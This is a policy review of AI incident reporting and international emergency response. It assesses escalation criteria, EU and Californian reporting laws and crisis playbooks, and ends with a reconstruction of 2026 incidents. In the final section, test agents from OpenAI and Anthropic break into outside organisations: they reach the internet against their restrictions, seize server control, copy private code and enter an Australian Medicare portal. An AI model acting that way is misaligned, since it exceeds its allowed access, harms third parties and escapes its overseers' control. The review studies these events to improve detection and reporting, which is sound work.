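5. Has it done a recognised kind of harm, and was the harm at least level 4 ("severe") on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require help from other countries?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
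8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

There are three possible results. *Escalate* means governments need to coordinate a response, *alert* means they should share information or offer help, and *discard* means no international response is needed.

The third criterion is modeled on the short list of diseases, such as smallpox and SARS, that governments must always report to WHO. Gomez and colleagues list three AI equivalents: a model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone steals a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a model. Officials would escalate these without waiting for evidence of harm. They argue that there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see the whole chain of events. For instance, a developer may learn that its weights were stolen,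 but it will not see what the thief does with them.

This is a good argument for having a list, but the AI version would be harder to apply. A laboratory can confirm smallpox, and WHO has written a case definition for it, but there is no agreed test for "loss of developer control". The term might cover an agent that keeps running for ten seconds after being told to stop, or only one that copies itself to a computer its developer can't reach. Gomez and colleagues accept the general point, arguing that triggers depend on agreed definitions and that definitions depend on data someone can collect.

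### The test on ten incidents

The researchers then applied the criteria to ten incidents:

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, including children | Escalate |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence ran a fake-news campaign with AI | Escalate |
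| A Russian-linked network planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Police in India stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
| Israel's army reportedly used AI to select targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

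Gomez and colleagues conclude that the criteria work reliably for sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role is clear. Harm that accumulates from many small incidents was harder to assess. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Each image might score just 2 or 3 for severity, so the incident escalated only because the fourth criterion let the researchers assess the images together.

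The researchers discarded the ricin case because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. But under Annex 2 of the health rules, an unknown cause is a reason to notify WHO. An official who follows the AI criteria could discard the first sign of a dangerous new use of AI because the investigation is unfinished.

The results also depend on judgement more than the flow chart suggests. Gomez and colleagues say the Grok images and the psychological harm passed the severity test as groups, but that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm and the scale has no way to combine categories. An official who followed the scale literally might therefore drop these two of the five escalations. It is also unclear which immediate trigger the Claude Code espionage met, unless any misuse of a model counts as its developer losing control of it.

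The test served its main purpose, which was to show where the criteria are hard to use. It can't show how often they would be right, because the researchers chose ten well-known incidents, wrote the criteria and judged the results themselves. Edelstein and colleagues could estimate how often Annex 2 was right because they tested far more events and had independent experts judge them. Gomez and colleagues suggest exercises with outside participants as a next step.

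### Four faults in the laws

Gomez and colleagues also use the test to find four faults in the AI Act and SB 53, and the legal texts support most of what they say.

#### Waiting for harm

The paper argues that both laws usually require harm before anyone has to report. This is right for California, and the paper correctly notes that the rule about deceptive models is an exception. However, the paper cites section 1107, which is part of the law's whistleblower protections. The reporting duty is in section 22757.13 of a different code. The definition there is slightly narrower than the one the paper quotes, because the theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, and property damage is not enough.

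The criticism only partly applies to Europe. The AI Act's definition does require harm in most cases, but the code of practice sets a five-day limit for reporting cybersecurity breaches, which include the theft of model weights whether or not it has caused harm. Companies that signed the code have therefore agreed to report a theft before anyone knows what the thief will do. A company that didn't sign could argue that it has no such duty.

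#### Judging incidents one at a time

Neither law has a general rule for adding up small incidents, but DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of banks and other financial firms, requires firms to combine related computer failures that have the same root cause.

The AI Act comes closer to this than the paper acknowledges. Its definition of a widespread infringement covers one company engaging in the same unlawful practice in at least three member states. But the definition helps only if the practice is unlawful and the system is high-risk.

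Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, find a similar fault in the Commission's draft guidance, which assumes that one system causes one incident. In their example, pricing programs at German petrol stations reacted to one another until prices rose, although nobody had told them to coordinate. Each company could truthfully say its own program had worked normally.

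#### Thresholds that are hard to test

A company has two days to decide whether it has caused a widespread infringement, and 15 days to decide whether it has infringed a rule that protects fundamental rights. Either question might take lawyers years to settle. Gomez and colleagues want thresholds that staff can check against their own records. Under DORA, for example, an incident can qualify for reporting if it affects more than 10 per cent of a firm's users or 100,000 clients, or lasts more than 24 hours.

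They think California's thresholds have the opposite problem. The figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion are clear, they say, but would miss a breach that did moderate harm to 10,000 people. This is partly a misreading, because those figures define only a catastrophic risk. A single bodily injury is enough to require a report if it results from stolen weights or a loss of control. But the law would not cover their example, because the harm they describe is psychological.

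#### Harm without a beginning or an end

The fourth fault, and the most important for anyone who wants to learn from public health, is that reporting laws are written for *discrete events*, which happen at a particular time and affect identifiable people. Gomez and colleagues contrast these with *standing conditions*, which are continuing harms such as psychological harm from chatbots and the gradual loss of reliable information.

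OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. (Gomez and colleagues include suicidal thoughts in this figure, but OpenAI gave a separate estimate of 0.15 per cent for users whose messages suggested suicidal plans or intent.) The estimate does not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, since people with psychosis would use it anyway. The reporting rules fit such cases badly because a company can't count 15 days from an incident that has no date.

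The paper's own criteria have the same problem. A popular chatbot always affects many countries at once, so its incidents always meet the cross-border test. Escalating on that test alone would mean escalating every such incident, but requiring more could mean the harm is never escalated.

The distinction Gomez and colleagues draw resembles the difference between SARS and HIV, though this is only an inference, since they do not make the comparison. Alerts suited SARS, a fast outbreak with a clear end. An alert could also have made the world aware of AIDS, but only repeated surveys could show whether it was getting worse.

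The resemblance to HIV is limited. People do not catch delusions from one another through ChatGPT as they catch a virus, so the harm does not necessarily grow by itself. Unlike any health minister dealing with HIV, a company also has records of its users' conversations and can change its model for everyone overnight.

### Measuring a standing condition

Gomez and colleagues recommend *tolerance-based monitoring*, which banks already use for fraud. A bank expects to lose some money to fraud every month and investigates when losses exceed a set limit. An AI company would report a harm when its rate or severity changed abnormally, or when the harm rose above an agreed level.

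This would take three steps. First, companies would have to agree on what they are counting. OpenAI looks for signs of psychosis and mania, while Anthropic has looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or decisions. Anthropic found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million conversations, but that figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 0.07 per cent. Second, companies would have to measure continuously instead of publishing an occasional study. Third, someone would have to set the limits.

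The choice of baseline can determine whether a company has to report a slow rise in harm. Suppose the rate of harmful conversations rises by 2 per cent a month, and a company must report when a month's rate is at least 25 per cent above the average of the previous six months. Each month will be only about 7 per cent above that average, so the company will never have to report, even though the rate doubles in three years. If the company compares each month with a fixed starting point, it will have to report after about a year.

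With a fixed starting point, the harm that existed at the beginning still counts as normal. Regulators would therefore also need an upper limit, and they would need to set it themselves because a company would have a reason to set its own limit high.

### Mandatory reports or confidential ones

Gomez and colleagues argue for mandatory reporting because AI developers see most dangers first and have the least reason to disclose them. Others prefer confidential reporting without blame, as in aviation. American pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations. As a result, regulators learn about near misses they would otherwise never hear of.

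Supporters of mandatory reporting and supporters of confidential reporting have partly different goals. Mandatory reports help a government hold a company responsible, while confidential reports help others avoid the same mistake. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that existing proposals conflict in their goals as well as their designs.

An invented example shows how the two approaches interact. Suppose an incident will cost a company $50 million in lawsuits and lost customers if it becomes public, and regulators discover one in five hidden incidents. With California's maximum fine of $1 million, hiding the incident costs $10.2 million on average, so the company will hide it if a report would become public. A fine would have to exceed $200 million to change that. European fines can, because they go up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover,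 which is $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. But if California keeps the report confidential, so that reporting costs only $5 million, the company is better off reporting even without a fine.

California already keeps reports secret, and the European code states that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing". Hennis speculates that this sentence may have encouraged OpenAI to report that its agents had taken over a German wiki, although nobody had died and no critical infrastructure had failed. Even so, the Commission can still fine a company for whatever its report reveals.

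Aviation's method would transfer only partly to AI. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, but only a few companies build the most powerful models, so a detailed report would often identify the company even without its name. To keep the company's identity confidential, officials would have to withhold the report, which would also keep its lessons from other developers. A yearly summary is too slow to help a competitor whose model already has the same fault. An agency could instead send other developers a short technical warning immediately and keep the full report secret.

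A strict duty to report can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Opponents of reporting HIV cases by name feared that people would avoid the test, and companies might similarly stop running tests whose results they would have to disclose. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring companies to monitor for problems as well as report them. California's whistleblower protections also help, because employees may know why their company avoided a test and be able to report it.

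The best arrangement is probably aviation's, which combines a legal duty to report serious events with a confidential, penalty-free channel for reporting near misses. The European code only partly matches this, because it requires companies to track near misses but not to disclose them.

Any wider duty to report could bring in more reports than officials can investigate. Suppose an agency can investigate 500 reports a year, and 20 companies each send one trivial report a week, partly to avoid a fine for not reporting. The agency would receive 1,040 reports a year, and a serious one may wait for months. WHO's staff had a milder version of this problem in 2004, when false rumours of avian influenza took up most of their waiting time.

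The risk of too many trivial reports is a reason to sort reports, but a weak reason to keep the reporting threshold high. Companies could send monthly totals for minor faults and individual reports only for unusual or severe ones. The risk also seems distant, because the laws cover few companies and exclude most incidents without serious harm. In October 2026, Bastians and Herbosch argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under European law but that future incidents might not be. For now, regulators are more likely to miss an important report than to receive too many trivial ones.

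## Plans for responding to an AI emergency, 2025–2026

After an agency receives a report of a dangerous AI incident, someone must check that the report is true, someone must have the authority to declare an emergency, and responders need a way to stop the harm. The reporting laws cover very little of this. From 2025, several researchers and institutes proposed plans for these steps, often borrowing from the rules for epidemics.

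### Emergency playbooks

The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, has called for an emergency playbook, a set of procedures that governments agree on before a crisis. Its *International AI governance* proposes that countries share report formats, secure ways to exchange information, early warning and a coordinated response. According to *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay by a humanitarian aid worker, the playbook separates failures of safety or reliability from security breaches and from malicious use.

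The division makes sense because each kind of incident needs different responders. A developer can repair a faulty model, but the police may have to find someone who is misusing one. At first, though, responders often won't know which kind they are facing. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. The aid worker thinks an AI emergency could look much like that. A playbook would therefore need first steps that work whatever the cause, such as finding out which suppliers the affected organisations have in common.

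The legal scholar Jon Truby describes a more detailed plan in *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, an essay that TIME published in December 2025. He argues that existing treaties already contain the parts of an AI playbook:

| Existing rules | What Truby would borrow | What the rules do not cover |
|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | A power to declare an emergency and coordinate the response | AI failures that make nobody ill |
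| Nuclear accident treaties | Rapid warnings to other countries | Anything except radiation |
| Telecommunications agreements | Quick permission to use emergency satellite equipment | Shutting a system down |
| Cybercrime conventions | Police contact points that answer at any hour | Accidents in which nobody suspects a crime |

Truby writes that governments "already possess the legal tools", but the last column suggests that this is overstated. The treaties are good templates, but none lets anyone declare an AI emergency or requires a country to warn others about a stolen AI model, so governments would still have to reach a new agreement.

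Truby defines an AI emergency as an extraordinary event, caused by AI, that risks severe harm across borders and that no country can handle alone. He would include events in which officials only suspect that AI is the cause. This avoids a fault in the escalation criteria of Gomez and colleagues, which let an official discard an incident while investigators are still looking for the cause.

His playbook has five parts: a set of triggers with a severity scale, a named global coordinator, reporting systems that let countries and companies exchange information within minutes, a way to reach the public by authenticated radio if the internet is unreliable, and a list of containment measures. These might include slowing risky AI services or switching power grids to manual control. Each country would also name a contact point available day and night, like the national focal points under the health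 rules.

The finance blog Naked Capitalism, introducing a reprint of Cecchetti and Lumsdaine's *AI and Systemic Risk* (2025), called it bizarre that the TIME essay presented panic as the real danger instead of breakdowns that nobody can readily fix. The criticism is partly fair, because the technical plans that Truby says governments have for patching servers and restoring networks would not recover a stolen model. But panic can also be part of the breakdown. Cecchetti and Lumsdaine warn that banks may come to depend on a few AI providers, and that fast automated reactions could make a market crash harder to stop.

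### Three earlier crises

Truby assumes governments can agree on a plan in advance, but Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt they will agree on much before a crisis. Their study for the London institute Chatham House, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, gives three reasons: the United States and China both want to lead in AI, private companies hold most of the relevant information, and even allies disagree about basic facts. A disaster could make cooperation possible for a short time. The study therefore examines what governments should prepare now to use that opportunity.

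For an answer, Chatham House compares three crises:

| Crisis | Response | Lasting result | Chatham House's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers together | Stricter rules for banks and a new Financial Stability Board | Shared harm, existing institutions, a well-understood cause and concentrated authority |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Companies and security experts shared information informally | Stronger British cyber authorities, but few international changes | Trusted experts and a limited problem, but no international body in charge |
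| COVID-19 | Governments improvised separately | Little new international machinery | Disputed origins, distrust of experts, a weak WHO and national self-interest |

The study draws four conditions for success from the financial crisis. The harm should be *symmetric*, hitting all the major powers at once. Capable institutions should already exist. People should agree on what happened and why, which the study calls "epistemic clarity". And a few officials or experts should have enough accepted authority to act quickly.

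COVID-19, in contrast, is "the failure mode that AI crisis governance must avoid". It was urgent and reached every country, but governments argued about where the virus came from, competed for vaccines and ignored the WHO, which had no enforcement powers. Chatham House concludes that a crisis is least likely to improve international rules if its origin is disputed, if experts have become politically divisive, or if governments can blame one another.

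Three chosen cases can't establish four conditions. Only the financial crisis led to major international reform, and it differed from COVID-19 in many other ways. For example, central banks could calm a panic by lending money, but no government could end the pandemic with a quick decision. The study's second list, of factors that help a crisis lead to reform, also differs from its list of conditions. It includes how leaders describe the crisis and the incentives of those involved, but not symmetric harm.

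Symmetric harm is the weakest of the four conditions. Chatham House says that all major economies faced bank failures and frozen credit in 2008, but China's banks kept lending and its economy grew by about 9 per cent in 2009. The study also counts the response to the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident as a success for international cooperation. Countries adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents within five months, even though the fallout harmed the Soviet Union and its neighbours far more than the United States and everyone knew which government to blame.

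The study does not examine SARS, which is an even better test because it can be compared directly with COVID-19. Mainland China and Hong Kong had nearly nine-tenths of the cases, Chinese officials had withheld information, and WHO had less legal authority in 2003 than in 2020. Governments still adopted binding rules two years later, although the study's reasoning implies that SARS should have led to little besides mutual blame.

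SARS supports the idea that preparation matters. WHO staff had been working on new regulations for nearly eight years when the outbreak became public, so governments already had a project to finish. The outbreak was also small and ended quickly, which made it easier for governments to agree afterwards.

The amended International Health Regulations have bound most countries since September 2025, so the verdict on COVID-19 is too harsh in one respect. Chatham House is right, however, that the Pandemic Agreement is incomplete.

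### Agreements drafted in advance

The study's most practical proposal is for governments to write "off-the-shelf" agreements now and adopt them when a crisis makes politicians willing. RAND, an American research institute, found a need for such agreements in simulated AI crises, where participants needed international cooperation but negotiated too slowly (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

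Chatham House sets three requirements for such a draft. Countries must agree on its basic purpose, obligations and vocabulary beforehand. The rest should be divided into separate modules, so that governments facing an AI-designed biological weapon could adopt the relevant part without reopening debate on banking. Existing institutions should be able to carry it out, because building new ones would take too long. The draft could also contain *red lines*, unacceptable risks or actions that would trigger agreed procedures.

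The main precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to reduce their use of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of chemicals used in refrigerators. American officials had a draft ready years before there was enough political support. (The study says the amendment sped up protection of the ozone layer, but these chemicals do little damage to ozone. They warm the climate.)

Negotiators at Kigali knew which chemicals they wanted to reduce, and could add their text to the Montreal Protocol, a successful treaty that had been in force since 1989. AI negotiators would lack both advantages, and their agreement would have to cover a crisis whose form nobody knows. Chatham House's modules would help only if someone correctly guessed which ones would be needed.

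A more serious problem is the suggestion that governments could postpone the hardest questions, such as enforcement and who pays, until they approve the final text. Negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement left their hardest questions to a later annex, which then held up the whole treaty. A crisis may help governments settle such questions, but it also makes clear to each government how much it stands to lose.

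A short agreement on one duty would be easier to prepare. Governments could promise to warn one another within a day or two if someone steals the weights of a powerful model or a developer loses control of one. This would fill the largest gap in current reporting laws. It would closely resemble the nuclear notification treaty that followed Chernobyl, and it wouldn't require countries to agree on how to regulate AI.

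### Who would verify and declare an emergency

A government that suspects an AI emergency may have to ask the company that built the model for information, whereas WHO can ask several laboratories to test a patient's blood. In the RAND exercises, governments depended on what the developer chose to share. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says technical expertise in advanced AI in the United States remains concentrated in a handful of companies. It expects voluntary sharing to become less adequate as it costs companies more.

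The national AI safety institutes, which already test models by agreement with developers, are the obvious candidates for independent checking. Chatham House wants governments to give them formal duties in a crisis. But they are small. In 2023 the British government promised its institute £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than a major AI company spends in a week. An institute could watch a model's public behaviour without the company's help, much as market regulators look for suspicious trades, but it would miss a model that misbehaves only inside the company's network.

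Some countries have begun to decide who would be in charge in an AI emergency. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, according to Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, which urges Australia to make AI incidents an explicit category in its own crisis framework. The Chinese system has four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) finds that prevention and warning still lack concrete procedures for AI. It proposes testing models for dangerous abilities before release and planning safety measures in advance for each level of danger. For the United States, the Oman Observer opinion article *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* proposes a council that would send weekly assessments to one White House official with the power to convene an emergency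 response.

Several reports focus on *loss of control*, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) treats it as one of three threats the American government should plan for, and draws on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where experts also prepare without knowing what will happen or when. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) calls for response protocols because a failure could spread through essential services. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025) distinguishes degrees of lost control, which lets officials treat a briefly unresponsive program differently from an escaped one.

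Truby has since written a second essay for TIME, *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*. According to a summary by his employer, the Centre for International Law at the National University of Singapore, he asks who could legitimately speak for humanity to an AI more intelligent than people. He wants a single authorised channel under the UN because he thinks companies and governments could make matters worse by contacting the AI separately.

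Chatham House's plan would leave less to individual judgement, because a government's emergency powers would begin automatically when an event met conditions already set in law. Officials could then demand data from companies and temporarily restrict AI services, subject to court review. This might prevent a delay like WHO's over Ebola in 2014. Financial regulators already use a similar method when they require banks that score above a set level of importance to hold more capital. The method is harder to apply to AI because there is no agreed measure of loss of control, whereas regulators can read a bank's size from its accounts.

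Shutting down a model by mistake could also be expensive. Suppose that a day without a popular model costs its users and developer $500 million, and that leaving it running during a real emergency would do $20 billion of harm. If a shutdown would prevent all of that harm, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real emergency is above 2.5 per cent. Shutdowns could therefore be justified even if most of the warnings that led to them were false. The developer would lose money on each shutdown, while most of the benefit would go to other people, so it would probably wait for stronger evidence than the public would want.

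It is probably best to start an investigation automatically when a trigger is met, but to have a named official decide on a shutdown. Officials could set a low threshold for the trigger because a mistaken demand for records does little harm. Turning off a service that hospitals use requires someone who can weigh the consequences and answer for the decision later.

### Isolation, tracing and field teams

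The closest counterpart to isolating a patient is shutting down a model or cutting its connection to the internet. If the model runs only on its developer's computers, this is much easier than isolating people, because one company can stop every copy at once, which no health ministry can do with a virus. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o in this way.

Chatham House wants developers to build two kinds of control into their systems. A *circuit breaker* interrupts particular outputs, such as help with a problem that is stopping someone from making a chemical weapon. A *kill switch* pauses or shuts down the system. Responders can't count on finding something like a kill switch by luck, as happened with the WannaCry worm. The worm checked whether a certain web address existed and stopped spreading if it did, so a researcher halted it by buying the address.

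Responses would have to be faster than they were for SARS, because an AI agent could spread a failure through connected networks in minutes. Some controls would have to work before any official had read a report. Shutting down a shared model would also affect every customer, including those for whom it was working properly, whereas a hospital can isolate one patient and treat the rest. Organisations that depend on the model would therefore need another way to keep working.

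Contact tracing would mean finding every system the model had reached. If an agent had broken out of a test, investigators would look at its network connections, the passwords it had used and any programs it had left on other machines. They would also check other products built on the same model, which might have the same fault. A company's logs can be far more complete than a patient's memory of the past two weeks. But some of the evidence would be on other people's computers, and the owners might refuse access or have deleted their records. The logs may also contain private conversations, so investigators would need limits on what they could read and keep, as health departments did with the names of people with HIV.

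Chatham House suggests staffing field teams with technical experts from allied countries' AI institutes. The teams would work rather like GOARN, WHO's outbreak response network. They could do much of their work remotely, but they would need access to the model and its records. A company might be as reluctant to grant this as governments have been to admit WHO. Countries could partly solve this problem by legally requiring companies to give access. The teams would also need experts who don't work for the company's competitors, and there may not be many of them.

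The comparison with isolation fails once someone has copied a model's weights. SARS ended even though health workers missed some patients, because each patient eventually recovered or died and stopped infecting others. A stolen file can remain just as usable for years. Suppose there are 1,000 copies and the authorities delete 99 per cent of them. If each of the ten remaining holders makes one copy a week for someone else, and every new holder does the same, there will be more than 1,000 copies again within seven weeks.

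A kill switch would not stop someone who has stolen a model's weights, since the thief controls the computer and can remove the switch. Anyone who downloads a model with published weights can do the same. Large models need expensive chips, so investigators could ask data centres to look for unauthorised copies in use. This would catch some thieves, but not a government running the model in its own buildings.

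After a model was stolen, the response would resemble HIV prevention more than SARS control. Officials would have to assume that the model was in circulation and try to reduce the harm. They could warn likely targets and help them fix the software flaws that the model can exploit. That work might continue for years, long after an emergency declaration had expired.

### A new agency or a network of existing ones

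These jobs need international coordination. NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. The agency would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, and give governments a trusted place to share information about dangerous models, but it would not license every model. It would build on the existing network of national AI institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

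Truby opposes a new "super agency" and wants to connect existing arrangements through the UN. Chatham House would start with the network of institutes and leave a formal organisation for later. It argues that crises usually strengthen existing mechanisms and rarely create new ones from nothing. The Financial Stability Board, for example, succeeded an earlier forum.

CERT, which the American government set up within two weeks of the Morris worm, is one exception to that rule. But a small office without powers is much easier to create than a treaty organisation. Such an organisation would need money and rules that many governments could accept, and negotiating them could take longer than the crisis.

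The network is quicker to use, but its present name describes measurement, not emergency response, and China was not a founding member. Allied institutes could share secrets more easily than a worldwide body could, which is a good reason for them to form the first response teams. But if a stolen model turned up in a country outside the alliance, they would have no right to follow it there and might have no one to call.

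The UN could include nearly every country, which Truby thinks would make emergency measures more legitimate and help countries with few AI experts. Chatham House raises a similar concern about fairness, because poorer countries had little say in the financial rules that followed the 2008 crisis, but it expects UN negotiations to be too slow during an emergency. The aid worker who described The Future Society's playbook points to another possible model, the system humanitarian agencies adopted after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. Under that system, one agency leads each kind of help, such as shelter or health, so that nobody has to settle who is responsible while people wait for help.

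Something similar would suit AI better than a large new agency or a loose network. The institutes could verify technical claims, financial regulators could deal with market failures, and cybersecurity teams could trace intrusions. A small permanent office under the UN could keep the list of contacts, run exercises and pass on warnings to countries outside the alliances. It would need little money and no power to inspect companies. It would have the same weakness as WHO, since it could tell every government about a dangerous model but couldn't make any of them shut it down.

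## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and how they were reported

In 2026, AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, broke into outside organisations' computers. The agents' developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were training or testing the models at the time and had not intended the break-ins. The dates in this table show how long some of the steps between each event and its announcement took. Blank cells are unknown dates.

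| Incident | Onset | Detection | Notice to those affected | Notice to government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July | By 16 July (Hugging Face); 20 July (OpenAI) | 20 July | By 16 July | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) |
| An OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June (18 June in the United States) | By 12 August (OpenAI) | 10 September | 10 September | 24 September |
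| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | | | | 30 July |

Anthropic's Claude models broke into three organizations during wrongly configured cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public didn't hear about the earliest break-in for at least three months. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Much more is known about how OpenAI's two incidents came to light.

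### Three warnings before the attack

During tests of how well two models could hack, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where programmers share AI models and data. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the tests. In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI describes three earlier occasions when its staff or monitoring tools noticed something wrong.

Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Staff correctly traced it to a hacking test, but those on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after a software server had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the server offline and rebuilt it. They restarted the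 tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI therefore had the information three times before the attack but failed to recognise its importance or decide to act on it. According to the company, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. It also says that agents' behaviour does not always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents. Clinics have the same difficulty with a disease that has no case definition, because a nurse can see that a patient is ill but has no rule for reporting it.

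OpenAI handled the software flaw much better. On 6 July, a day after finding the damage, it told JFrog, which makes the server software. Security teams have reported flaws to software makers for decades and know whom to contact. OpenAI had no equally settled routine for a misbehaving agent, and began adding one to its response plan only after the attack.

Critics have focused on these missed chances. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company failed to act on several warning signs, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

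OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company designed the comparison after it knew what to look for. An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it, and in June nobody stopped the test. The more important change may be that OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

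### Two investigations of one attack

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its security software, which uses an AI model to sort alerts, flagged the intrusion within five days of its start. By 16 July the company had closed the flaws, replaced the affected passwords and keys, told law enforcement and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company knew that AI agents had carried out the attack but not which model they used.

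The investigators had to examine more than 17,000 recorded events. They first gave the records to commercial AI models, but safeguards meant to stop attackers blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. They then ran a model with published weights on their own computers and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network. While investigating on 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. In *Now we have a timeline of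 the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) says his favourite detail is that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking the victim to cancel passwords that the victim had already cancelled. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation told reporters that the FBI knew about the attack before OpenAI noticed it.

Each company held part of the evidence, as Mexico and the United States did early in the 2009 influenza outbreak. If Hugging Face already had the server's name on 17 July, sharing it that day could have solved the mystery three days sooner. But victims have reasons to withhold such details during an investigation, especially when they do not know who attacked them.

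### Eighty-three days in Australia

After the July attack, OpenAI searched the records of billions of agent runs for similar behaviour, much as epidemiologists search old hospital files after describing a new disease. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented a break-in at the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website about spending by Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

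Early on 19 June, Australian time, an agent researching medical spending got around the controls on a site run by the agency Services Australia and read files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, at least 29 days after learning of the break-in. It used an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody opened the message for almost 36 hours.

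Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the national cybersecurity centre the same day. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator only heard nine days after the email. Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), he did not believe at that stage that the agent had accessed any personal information.

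Albanese complained mainly about the delay. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that his deputy, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived. By then OpenAI's security team had known about the break-in for about three weeks.

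Most of the 83 days between the break-in and the email passed before OpenAI noticed anything. The company could have written about a month earlier, as soon as it knew, and the government could have saved several days by reading and forwarding the message faster. National focal points exist to prevent this kind of delay in disease reporting, but OpenAI wrote to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

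### Timing the incidents with 7-1-7

The 7-1-7 target for outbreaks was not designed for companies, so this is only an illustration.

| | Detection within 7 days | Notification within 1 day | First responses within 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, as the victim | Yes: 5 days at most | Unclear | Yes |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | No: 8 days to the first alert that led to the discovery | Yes: 1 day after that alert | Mostly |
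| OpenAI and Services Australia, Medicare | No: 43 to 54 days | No: at least 29 days | Unclear |

OpenAI stopped the hacking tests on 20 July and had shut down nearly all work with the models involved by 23 July. It found one more version of the internal model still running and shut it down on 29 July, which is why the table says "mostly". The detection result is generous to OpenAI because it counts the delay from the attack. Counting from the first warning in May would make the delay 54 days.

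A seven-day detection target is too slow for an attack like this one. About a week passes between one SARS infection and the next, so a week's delay by a health department allows roughly one more round of infections. According to OpenAI's timeline, Hugging Face's system first disclosed confidential data at 4.38 a.m. UTC on 11 July. Other agents had access to the stolen credentials 26 minutes later, and within 45 hours agents had copied private source code. A company that detected the attack in exactly seven days would have met the target but been five days too late to protect the code.

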